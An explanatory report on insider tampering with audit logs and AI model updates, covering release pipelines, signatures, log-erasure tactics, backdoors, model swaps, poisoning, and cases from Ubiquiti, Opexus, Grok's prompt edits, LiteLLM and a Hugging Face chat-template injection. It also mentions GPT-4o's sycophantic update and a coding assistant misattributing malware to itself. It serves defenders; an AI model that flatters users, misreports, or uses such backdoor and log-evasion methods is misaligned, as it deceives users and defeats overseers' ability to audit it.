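# Insider log tampering and compromised model updates in AI systems

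## Insiders, audit logs and model updates

The operator of an AI system in public service often changes it by retraining the model, rewriting the instructions that go with every conversation, or replacing the software that runs it. Each of these changes is a model update, and users usually notice only that the answers are different. A compromised model update is one that somebody ships to make the system do something its operator never approved. An audit log is the time-ordered record of who did what on the operator's systems, which investigators consult when an update proves to be bad. Insider log tampering is the alteration of that record by someone whose job gives them access to it.

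In personnel security, "insider" often has a narrower meaning than "employee". In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) reserve it for a person who betrays trust by using legitimate access in ways that could cause harm. The UK's personnel security authority used a similar definition until 2023, then widened it to anyone who has or once had authorised access, so "insider" can now mean a few offenders or the whole staff. An intruder with a stolen staff password is not an insider in the narrow sense but has much the same powers, and the log will record the intruder's actions under the employee's name.

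The harm an insider can do depends on which systems they can access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of insider risk. "Basic" risk comes from staff with no access to the systems that process model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), while "sophisticated" risk comes from staff who have such access or can request it for a limited time. The company's security standard covered basic risk and excluded sophisticated risk. It addressed theft of the weights rather than alteration, and it belonged to an older version of the company's policy, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Still, staff who could alter a model's weights directly would mostly fall into the sophisticated category that the standard excluded. Researchers now also discuss AI agents with privileged access as possible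 insiders, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers a rogue model that manipulates the training of its successors.

### From training to the serving machines

OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually full account of one model update, because the update went wrong. In April 2025 the company changed GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The harm was unintentional, but an attacker would have to get a compromised update through the same release process or find a way around it.

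OpenAI fine-tuned a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses, then ran reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff tested several small adjustments separately and merged them into one candidate. The candidate went through automated evaluations, hands-on use by expert testers, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the metrics looked good and the company launched the update. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, staff edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's text, to soften the update's effect. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The service changed three times within five days, twice through the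 weights and once through the system prompt.

The people who can change the outcome of training are those who write the training code, select the data and set the reward signals. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the records each training run should produce: the identity and version of each dataset, the code and configuration, a snapshot of the software environment, the main training settings and random seeds, the type of hardware, the start and end times, and checksums of the training logs and output files. A signature should then bind these records to the exact file the run produced. Checking a run during training is much harder. As *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out, the weights change at every step, so there is no stable fingerprint to compare them with, and a full record of the weights, gradients and data batches at each step would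 probably exceed the available storage.

The finished model is then stored as files. Anyone who can write to that storage can replace one, even someone who had no part in the training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes such an attacker, for example a malicious maintainer or someone with a hijacked publishing account, who can overwrite a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) but has no access to the victim's private training data. The storage step should record who read or overwrote which file, and on whose authority. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second person's authorisation, which lapses after a limited time.

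Many models are quantized before anyone runs them, which means their weights are stored at lower numerical precision so that the file fits on smaller machines. A third party usually does this for open-weight models. As Liu and Tsai (2026) show in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the developer signs the original weights, but the user runs a different file from someone else. The record of the conversion has to name the source file, the settings, the calibration data and the software used.

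The next step is approval. Anyone who can approve a release, or alter the test results that approval depends on, can change what users get. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise a deployment, and a log of who approved it, what testing was done and how the model should behave. By that standard, the record of the GPT-4o launch should include the testers' unease as well as the favourable numbers. Executives are especially difficult to guard against at this step because they often have the authority to override security controls and can explain unusual access as a business need.

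Operations staff and any cloud partner that hosts the model can change what runs on the serving machines. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodic checks that the model in service still matches its approved fingerprint, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a signed deployment record that links the fingerprint of the deployed weights to a statement from the hardware and to the key that will sign the model's outputs. It was a single company author's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and it expired in October 2026 while still a work in progress.

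Checking only the weights would have missed OpenAI's Sunday change. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an implant added after release can leave the weights untouched and sit in prompts, plugins, stored memory or configuration. An unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 was of this sort. The serving software and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model reads, therefore need the same records as the weights.

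### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprints in these records are hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Sharif's draft uses, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. "Hello", which differs by a single bit, produces 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. A weights file of several hundred gigabytes also produces 64 characters. An attacker would need around 2^256 guesses to find a second file with the same hash as a given one. An insider who prepares both files, one to show the reviewers and one to ship, would need around 2^128 guesses because any matching pair will do, but that is still far from feasible.

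A published hash gives little protection if an attacker can replace it along with the file. Digital signatures address this problem. After reviewers approve a file, the release manager computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Every serving machine holds the matching public key. When a file arrives, the machine recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. If one bit of the file has changed, the check fails, and an attacker without the secret key cannot produce a new signature that passes.

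A successful signature check proves that someone with the key signed these exact bytes, but the bytes may still be unsafe. Liu and Tsai observe that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. An insider who holds the release key can do the same.

Hashes and signatures can reveal that a file was changed, but only if someone checks them against a reference that the attacker could not also change. Preventing the change requires other controls, such as permissions that block writes or write-once storage, which accepts new records but blocks alterations for a set period. A serving machine can also keep a tampered file from being used by refusing to load any file whose signature fails. Checking a log can rarely prevent harm in this way, because the act an entry describes is usually over by the time anyone reads it.

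### Ways to damage a log

Intruders can corrupt a log without deleting all of it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2017), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes intruders who remove or modify only the traces likely to draw attention and leave enough data for the system to look normal.

| What the insider does | What an investigator finds | What may still expose it |
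|---|---|---|
| Deletes entries or whole files | A gap, or a log that merely looks short | A copy on another machine, or a count of entries kept elsewhere |
| Edits entries | A complete log with wrong contents | A copy, or a hash of the original |
| Shortens the retention period | Nothing, once the period has run out | The record of the changed setting, or a copy with its own retention period |
| Switches logging off | A quiet stretch | The record of the switch, or other systems' logs for the same hours |
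| Acts under another person's name | A genuine entry that names the wrong account holder | Login times, device records, the colleague's whereabouts |
| Writes false entries from the start | An intact log of things that did not happen | Evidence from outside the log |

Shortening log retention is an easy tactic to overlook, because the system then deletes the evidence on schedule and the insider need do nothing more. Nickolas Sharp, an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti, cut the retention of some logs to one day. Switching logging off takes no special skill either. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) notes that anyone with sufficient permissions in a cloud account can do it, and *MemTraceDB* (2025) describes a database administrator who turns the audit log off, acts, and turns it on again.

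A log can record an account name without identifying the person who used it, a problem that came up early in machine learning. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, from a security researcher's blog, describes a hypothetical attacker who replaces a model file with a backdoored one and then denies it. The post recommends having the operating system log every access to the file, and its sample entry includes the time, the program and the account. But the account is "ubuntu", the default name on many cloud machines running Ubuntu. If several administrators share it, the entry is accurate but doesn't show which of them accessed the file.

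False entries are the hardest to deal with using cryptography. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, tests its log against an adversary who can change, delete, insert, reorder or cut off records after they are written. The test assumes that the component writing the records does so correctly, and the paper states that it does not guarantee that every event was logged when it occurred. Hash chains and Merkle trees, the structures behind most tamper-evident logs, share this limit. They protect records only once they exist, so they do not protect against entries that were false when written or events that were never logged.

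### Sabotage, subversion and the model swap

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity by their aim. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable, or more expensive to run. Ordinary performance tests should catch most of it. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Its mildest form is a systematic political bias, which repeated questioning will bring out. A backdoor is harder to find because the bad behaviour appears only in response to a chosen trigger. For instance, the model might write insecure code only for government projects. The most serious form is what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judged that models at the time of writing could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

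In a model swap, the attacker trains a compromised model separately and substitutes it for the approved weights. The replacement may be sabotaged or subverted. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about swaps than about direct tampering with weights, which they think leaves clear traces, and they consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence. But their examples of direct tampering, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, are crude. *Weight-Space Backdoors* covers targeted edits meant to change a model's output only under chosen conditions. These edits may not cause the sudden loss of quality that reveals added noise. A signature check would catch both crude and targeted edits made after signing.

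Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data a model will learn from. The organisation then produces the compromised model itself in an approved training run, so the model has a correct hash and a valid signature. Poisoning pre-training data requires no inside access, since much of that data comes from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning the later fine-tuning data usually does require an insider, because companies mostly keep that data private. An insider might therefore use either method, but the evidence of a swap is in the storage and release records, while the evidence of poisoning is in the data.

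"Poisoned update" has another meaning in federated learning, where many phones or hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. There, it means a harmful change sent to the server by a dishonest participant. The participant has no authority over the release, and the usual defences limit how far any one contribution can move the average. In the insider case, a compromised update instead goes from the operator to the machines that serve users.

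### One person, both systems

Log tampering and model tampering are related because the same people often run both systems. An engineer who can push a new model to the serving machines may well administer those machines and the logs they write. *MemTraceDB* describes database audit logs as entirely under the administrator's control. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens the genetic designs AI agents produce, acknowledges the same weakness in its own first release. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes to match. Such a rewrite is detectable only if an outside party already holds a copy of the latest hash.

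Tampering with logs can let an insider repeat an attack as well as escape punishment for it. OpenAI traced its April failure to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. That explanation depends on reliable records of what went into the update. If someone had added the new signal to sabotage the model and then edited the records, the failure would have looked like the same honest mistake, and restoring the earlier version would have left that person in a position to try again.

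The attacker to plan for has valid credentials for at least one step of the update process, knows what the organisation monitors, and can alter the logs on the machines they administer. They cannot break the hash function or forge a signature without the key. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt an attack on a model, though less likely than nation-states, which may recruit insiders. They base this rating on motive and access, not on a count of cases. The attacker becomes much more dangerous if they hold the signing key, which lets them make a bad update look approved, or control every copy of the log, which lets them make it look as though somebody else approved the update.

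## Case records of insiders who altered logs or AI systems

Court files describe a few insiders who damaged logs to hide their actions, and company statements describe a few people who changed AI systems without permission. No case below involves both. The evidence on log tampering therefore comes from ordinary business systems, though the cloud accounts and databases involved are much like those that hold model weights.

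### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Sharp joined Ubiquiti in August 2018 as a senior developer. His own credentials gave him access to the company's code on GitHub and to its account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, which he administered. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used that access to download gigabytes of confidential data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*).

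He altered the log retention policies and renamed session files so that colleagues would appear responsible. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity events and news company, quotes the indictment as alleging that he set a one-day retention period on certain AWS logs. Prosecutors described the retention change itself as damage to the company's systems, although it broke nothing that a user would notice.

In January 2021 Sharp was working on the team repairing the effects of the breach. A culprit on such a team can see which leads colleagues are following and perhaps steer them elsewhere. He also sent Ubiquiti a ransom note, posing as an anonymous hacker. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, in return for the stolen data and the location of a supposed backdoor (a hidden way into the network). When the company refused to pay, he published some of the files.

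Sharp's home internet address linked him to the theft. He had mostly used Surfshark, a virtual private network (VPN) service that routes a customer's traffic through its own machines so that other sites do not see the customer's address. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, a temporary internet outage at his home exposed his real address. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* reports that this happened while he was copying code repositories from GitHub, and that a log captured the address. It isn't clear from these accounts whose log it was, but GitHub keeps its own records, which a retention rule in AWS does not affect.

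The FBI searched Sharp's home in Portland, Oregon, on 24 March 2021. Sharp told the agents that he had not used Surfshark before the breach was discovered. When they confronted him with records showing that he had bought the service in July 2020, he said someone else must have used his PayPal account. As an AWS administrator at Ubiquiti, he had no way to alter those purchase records.

A few days after the search, Sharp approached the press as an anonymous whistleblower. He claimed that an unidentified attacker had gained root access, the highest level of control, to the company's AWS accounts. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20% between 30 and 31 March, erasing more than $4 billion of market value. Gaps in a company's logs make such a story hard to rebut, so they can help the insider who made them both to hide his actions and to spread a false account of them.

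Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and making false statements to the FBI. In May a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution. This is the best established of the cases here because, given his plea, the main facts are not seriously disputed.

### The Akhter brothers at Opexus

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter are twins who worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had served prison sentences after pleading guilty in 2015 to crimes that included conspiring to access government computers, and Muneeb had also admitted obstructing justice. Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. The company told the cybersecurity news outlet CyberScoop that it had run seven-year background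 checks (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). The 2015 convictions were just too old for those checks to cover, and the company has since extended its checks to ten years.

The courts have established less than prosecutors alleged. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's page for possible victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* draws on court records and trial evidence for its account that the brothers deleted about 96 databases and destroyed evidence. The detail about the logs comes from the department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), which a grand jury returned before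 the plea and the trial. Neither the plea nor the verdict required a court to confirm every allegation in the indictment.

Opexus fired both men in a remote meeting on the afternoon of 18 February 2025. Prosecutors set out what followed almost minute by minute:

| Approximate time | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus disables Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
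| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access |
| 4:56 | Muneeb blocks other users from an agency's database, then deletes it |
| 4:58 | He deletes a production database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs from database servers after deleting databases |
| 5:14 | Sohaib says that the authorities will probably raid the house; Muneeb says that he will clean up |
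| 5:44 | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear all event and application logs from a Windows server |
| 5:52 | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | He copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his work laptop to a USB drive |

By this account, Muneeb began thinking about the logs only after he had started deleting databases. Sharp altered his employer's logs while the theft was still going on. An improvised clean-up is easier to defeat, because a server that sends log entries to another machine as it writes them will already have sent the entries for the first deletions.

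Prosecutors also allege that the brothers used the AI tool when they did not know the commands they needed. The indictment quotes the two questions but not the answers, so it does not show how much the tool helped. It also alleges that the brothers deleted event logs. If they did, a lack of expertise was not much of an obstacle, and an organisation shouldn't assume that only its most skilled administrators could erase a log.

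The clean-up continued for several days. Prosecutors allege that a co-conspirator reinstalled the operating system on both men's work laptops around 21 February, which erased their contents. The brothers then returned the wiped laptops to the company, according to the Justice Department's December 2025 announcement of the arrests, *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*.

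Investigators could still date events to the minute, so a good deal of evidence must have survived. The indictment does not explain where most of it came from, or how investigators obtained the brothers' spoken words. The most telling surviving evidence is the questions Muneeb typed into the AI tool, which are evidence of intent as well as action. Clearing the logs on Opexus's servers would not have removed those questions from the AI provider's records or from the device he used.

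Several agencies temporarily lost the systems they use to handle freedom-of-information requests, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*. The outage made the problem evident without any logs, so erasing them could at best have hidden who was responsible, and two engineers whom Opexus had fired that afternoon were obvious suspects. Opexus and the security firm Mandiant investigated, according to FEDagent's *Contractor's Background Checks Under Scrutiny after Massive Breach*. Opexus said it helped customers restore data. In early 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, the committee's chair, was still asking whether the company had recovered the deleted databases.

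The company had cut off one brother's access at the moment of dismissal but left the other connected. It admitted to CyberScoop that it had not handled the terminations appropriately. An AI developer faces the same problem but has more to revoke, including release keys and access to training machines and weight storage.

Defenders may learn more from an earlier, less visible misuse of access. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the firings, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's public portal. Sohaib looked it up with a database query and passed it on, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. This conduct led to the password-trafficking conviction. Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests that Opexus had noticed it. The company fired the brothers because it had learned of Sohaib's old conviction.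 The query caused no outage, and a single query by an engineer with database access looks like ordinary work.

Prosecutors also allege a larger theft of credentials, in which Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, tried them on other websites, and got into victims' email accounts in hundreds of instances. According to the indictment, this continued until December 2025, nine months after agents searched Sohaib's home.

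The court first set Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September 2026. The Justice Department's page for victims, updated in July, lists one sentencing hearing, on 16 December 2026, and does not name the brother it concerns. No public report of a sentence for either man seems to have appeared by early December.

### The accusation at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said that its commercial products and main large language models were unaffected, and that online rumours that the incident involved more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. The intern denied responsibility. ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The sabotage remains an allegation,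 since a lawsuit is not a court finding.

If the accusation is true, the intern did this with modest access. Interns do not normally approve releases or administer the company's logs, but a researcher who shares machines and code with a team can affect other people's training runs. Sabotage during training is also hard to recognise because runs often fail or disappoint for innocent reasons, and a team may spend weeks looking for a bug before anyone suspects a colleague.

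The dispute also shows why an accused person might want a tamper-evident log. ByteDance both made the accusation and ran the systems whose records would support or undermine it, so an outsider would have to trust that nobody at the company had edited those records. A log that ByteDance could not edit without detection would have let the intern test the claim against him. It would also have made the company's evidence more convincing if the claim was true.

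### The Grok prompt changes

The two known changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are better established because xAI acknowledged both. They involved the system prompt, not the weights. In February 2025, users got Grok to display its instructions and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking for approval, believing it would help. The company reversed it.

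On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing its review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review (a form of separation of duties) and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

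These two episodes are the closest public examples of an insider shipping a compromised update to a widely used AI system. In February, by xAI's account, one employee could change the instructions for every user without a second person's approval. In May, somebody got around an existing review process. xAI has not explained how. Other developers would want to know, because a reviewer who carelessly approved the change, an administrator who could skip the review and an intruder using stolen credentials would each call for a different remedy.

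Nothing suggests that anyone altered a log in either episode. xAI could give the time of the May change to within minutes, which implies that some record of it survived. But users raised the alarm both times. In February they could read the prompt, and in May the replies were so strange that thousands of people noticed. If the May edit had only slanted Grok's answers slightly on one subject, users might have mistaken this for the model's ordinary bias.

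In a more recent case, prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee in October 2026 over a hidden recorder. They allege spying, not tampering with a model or a log.

### What exposed them, and the cases nobody sees

In 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of 49 cases of insider sabotage in American organisations. Most of the insiders had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access at the time of the attack. Most used compromised accounts, shared accounts or secret accounts they had created, which would have made the logs misleading even if nobody edited them. In most cases the organisation noticed only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working.

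The Akhter case fits that pattern well, since a privileged engineer attacked just after losing his job. However, none of those findings measures how often insiders tamper with logs. Insiders can hide their identity by using a colleague's account or by deleting a log, but how often they do the first doesn't show how often they do the second. The study is also more than twenty years old and predates the cloud services in which Sharp worked.

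In the cases where investigators identified a culprit, they relied at least partly on evidence that the culprit did not control. Sharp could shorten the retention of his employer's AWS logs but could not remove his purchase from Surfshark's records. Muneeb Akhter could delete databases, and allegedly event logs, but his questions to the AI tool survived. Because these are only the cases in which a culprit was identified, they do not show that insiders nearly always leave such evidence.

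That conclusion does not follow from these cases, because insiders who leave no such trace do not end up in court files. SecureWorld's article on Sharp quotes the security researcher Larry Ponemon as saying that a smart insider can hide a crime "for months, for years, sometimes forever." Sharp might have stayed hidden longer if his home internet had not failed when it did.

Case records can badly mislead because they omit insiders who were never caught. Suppose that 100 insiders tamper with logs. Fifty are careless, and investigators catch 80% of them. The other fifty are careful, and investigators catch 10%. The case files will then describe 40 careless insiders and 5 careful ones. Anyone who generalizes from the files will conclude that about nine in ten log tamperers are careless, when the true share is half. They will also overestimate how well investigations work, because the files leave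 out the 55 people who were not caught.

Decisions by companies and prosecutors further limit what case records show. A company may prefer to dismiss somebody quietly, and prosecutors choose charges they can prove. Muneeb Akhter pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud, so a researcher counting convictions by offence would not find log tampering in his entry.

The bias is probably worse for AI systems because a backdoor is easy to miss, unlike 96 missing databases or a chatbot that keeps bringing up South Africa. There is no public case of an insider backdooring a commercial model and then doctoring the logs, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. An organisation could measure its own detection rate by having trusted staff make harmless unauthorised changes, some with the matching log entries removed, and counting how many its monitoring team finds. It would then know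 the total number of attempts, which court cases can't show.

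## Case records of malicious updates

The attacks in this section all came from outside the organisations they hit, through the usual routes by which developers receive new software, models and datasets. In the best documented one, the attackers used a staff member's account, so the wrong person's name is in some of the surviving records. Nearly all of the attacks delivered malicious code, meaning a program that steals passwords or takes over the machine it runs on. There is much less public evidence of attacks that alter a model so that it answers differently.

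### LiteLLM and the compromised scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications to AI models from many providers, and it often holds the access keys for all of them. Users can install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts its downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two versions on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that LiteLLM's developer, BerriAI, had not made.

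The attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for weaknesses. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the first theft to late February, when an autonomous agent exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository and took a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some of the old access remained. On 19 March TeamPCP used that access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component. A tag is a label for one state of the code, and anyone with write access can move it to another. Projects that requested the component by a redirected tag therefore received malicious code under the same version name.

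BerriAI ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test and publish each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed how they had set up the pipeline. Every step ran in one shared environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version. A compromised scanner could therefore read the publishing token. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets within reach of the job that ran Trivy, in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

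This explanation is likely but unproven. Boost Security sampled the build logs for 19 to 24 March and found that the job had installed a clean version of Trivy in each one. A poisoned version may have reached a developer's machine or another job through a different channel, and nobody has publicly identified the machine that leaked the token. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) nevertheless accepts Trivy as the source.

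Published accounts also disagree about how the two releases were published, the last step of the attack. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence firm, wrote that BerriAI's poisoned build produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported that the attackers bypassed the build and uploaded the packages directly. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK answered that the accounts covered different stages of one attack, but its report had described both the theft and the publishing. A direct upload fits the evidence better, since neither release had a matching tag in LiteLLM's source repository.

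Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran its malicious code when a program loaded the proxy component. Version 1.82.8, released 13 minutes later, added a file that Python executes every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program loaded the proxy. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and keys for model providers, and sent them to the attackers. The analyses by Snyk, Boost Security and SOCRadar describe this theft and do not mention any change to a model's answers. Malicious code in the proxy could have changed them, because the proxy handles every prompt and reply.

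### The integrity checks that passed

Python's installer, pip, can check each downloaded file against a published hash. As Snyk explains, the malicious releases passed this check because the attackers had published them with valid credentials, and the hashes matched the malicious files. Many projects keep a lock file, which lists the exact versions and hashes to install, and one made before 24 March would have kept them on an older release. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the software with everything it needs, was not affected because it fixed its versions in advance.

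Nobody routinely compared the published package with the source code, a check that would have exposed both releases immediately. BerriAI later ran this check on 20 earlier PyPI releases and found that they all matched. It also began signing its Docker images.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature would have prevented the attack. The feature lets a project publish from a named build workflow with credentials that expire quickly, so there is no long-lived token to steal. But an attacker who controls the build workflow can still publish through it. Attackers had already compromised Ultralytics, another widely used AI library, through its build pipeline in December 2024. Snyk describes the LiteLLM and Ultralytics attack chains as similar.

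### Who noticed, and when

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, noticed the attack because his laptop froze. The attackers' startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the file again. This mistake soon filled the machine with about 11,000 processes.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces McMahon's conversation with Claude Code, the AI coding assistant he used to investigate. The assistant first told him that the suspicious pattern was not malware and attributed it to a runaway process of its own. It found the malicious file about half an hour into the investigation. McMahon's own project used an old, safe version of LiteLLM. The malicious release had arrived through a code editor plugin that depended on LiteLLM, without McMahon choosing to install it.

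There are at least four figures for how long the releases were available before PyPI quarantined them. Quarantine stops people from installing a package while staff investigate. All four figures count from the first upload, at 10:39 UTC.

| Account | Time available | Quarantine (UTC) | Downloads of the bad releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | About 11:19 | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 | 46,996 |
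| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 13:11 | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 | Not given |

The shorter figures are almost certainly wrong. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI, found the malicious file in it and emailed PyPI's security team. This contradicts his company's later estimate that the quarantine began at 11:25. PyPI says the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which also gives 11:58. If BerriAI were right, PyPI would have quarantined the package 39 minutes before anyone reported it. PyPI carried out the quarantine and holds the records, so its figure deserves the most weight.

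The Hacker News and SOCRadar were still repeating the incorrect 40-minute figure in August. A search of old build records that stopped at 11:19 would miss nearly two hours of installations. LiteLLM's advice to users was more cautious than its own estimate, since it told them to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect.

Automated builds may fetch the same package many times a day, so the download count doesn't equal the number of victims. It does show how few users had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were taking whatever release was newest. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious releases.

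The attackers also interfered with the public record of the attack. At 12:49 they used Dholakia's GitHub account to close the main public warning about the release. Hijacked accounts belonging to real developers filled the discussion with remarks such as "Thanks, that helped!" Boost Security counted 293 such remarks among the 334 comments. An archive of GitHub's public events, which the attackers did not control, preserved the time of the closure and the account used.

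The same account's next actions made the hijacking obvious. Within minutes, the intruder had used it to change the descriptions of 15 company repositories to "teampcp owns BerriAI" and make 70 private ones public. Without those changes, the earlier entry would have suggested that Dholakia, BerriAI's chief executive, was suppressing a warning about his own product.

### The August estimates of reach

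In August 2026 CloudSEK published a list of organisations whose secrets the attackers might hold. Its headline figures, which other outlets repeated, were more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK had obtained, through confidential sources, files that it believed the attackers had captured, and worked out which organisation each file came from. It cautioned that the figures described "reconstructed exposure" and did not prove that every listed organisation had been compromised.

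CloudSEK's own explanation does not support the pipeline figure. The company told The Hacker News that the 434,000 were captured files and data transfers, and that it had not established how many distinct pipelines they represented. The number of organisations is firmer, though it varies with the method. Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, gives the lower count of 2,186, while SOCRadar worked from 2,188 records.

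Most of these organisations were not victims of the LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95%) already appeared in the data before 24 March, the day the malicious versions were released. The other 103 first appear on that day. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the poisoned version of Trivy.

LiteLLM may have exposed more than 103 organisations. Some of the others on the list may also have installed it, and files from build systems would not necessarily reveal an infected laptop like McMahon's. But the list mostly records the compromise of a security scanner, so "the LiteLLM breach" is a misleading name for it.

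Confirmed harm is hard to count, but some cases have been described. The company Mercor said that the malicious LiteLLM releases had affected it. CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

### Mir2k and the template that came later

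The next case involved model files themselves. Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing AI models, and many people download models from it in the GGUF format, which packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file. In November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark found five malicious models from two accounts, and that users had downloaded these models 2,428 times by 27 November.

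Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which uploaded them on 22 November as "uncensored" versions of existing models. Both files had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part that the software running the model never reads. One of the two copies was compressed so that no recognisable signature showed. At that point the chat templates were clean, and nothing in the files would have started the program.

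On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones added a hidden instruction telling the model to begin every reply with a line of code. If a user pasted that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, the code would extract the hidden program from the model file and run it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control of the computer. The account revised the templates again the same day so that the code would find the model file wherever the user had saved it.

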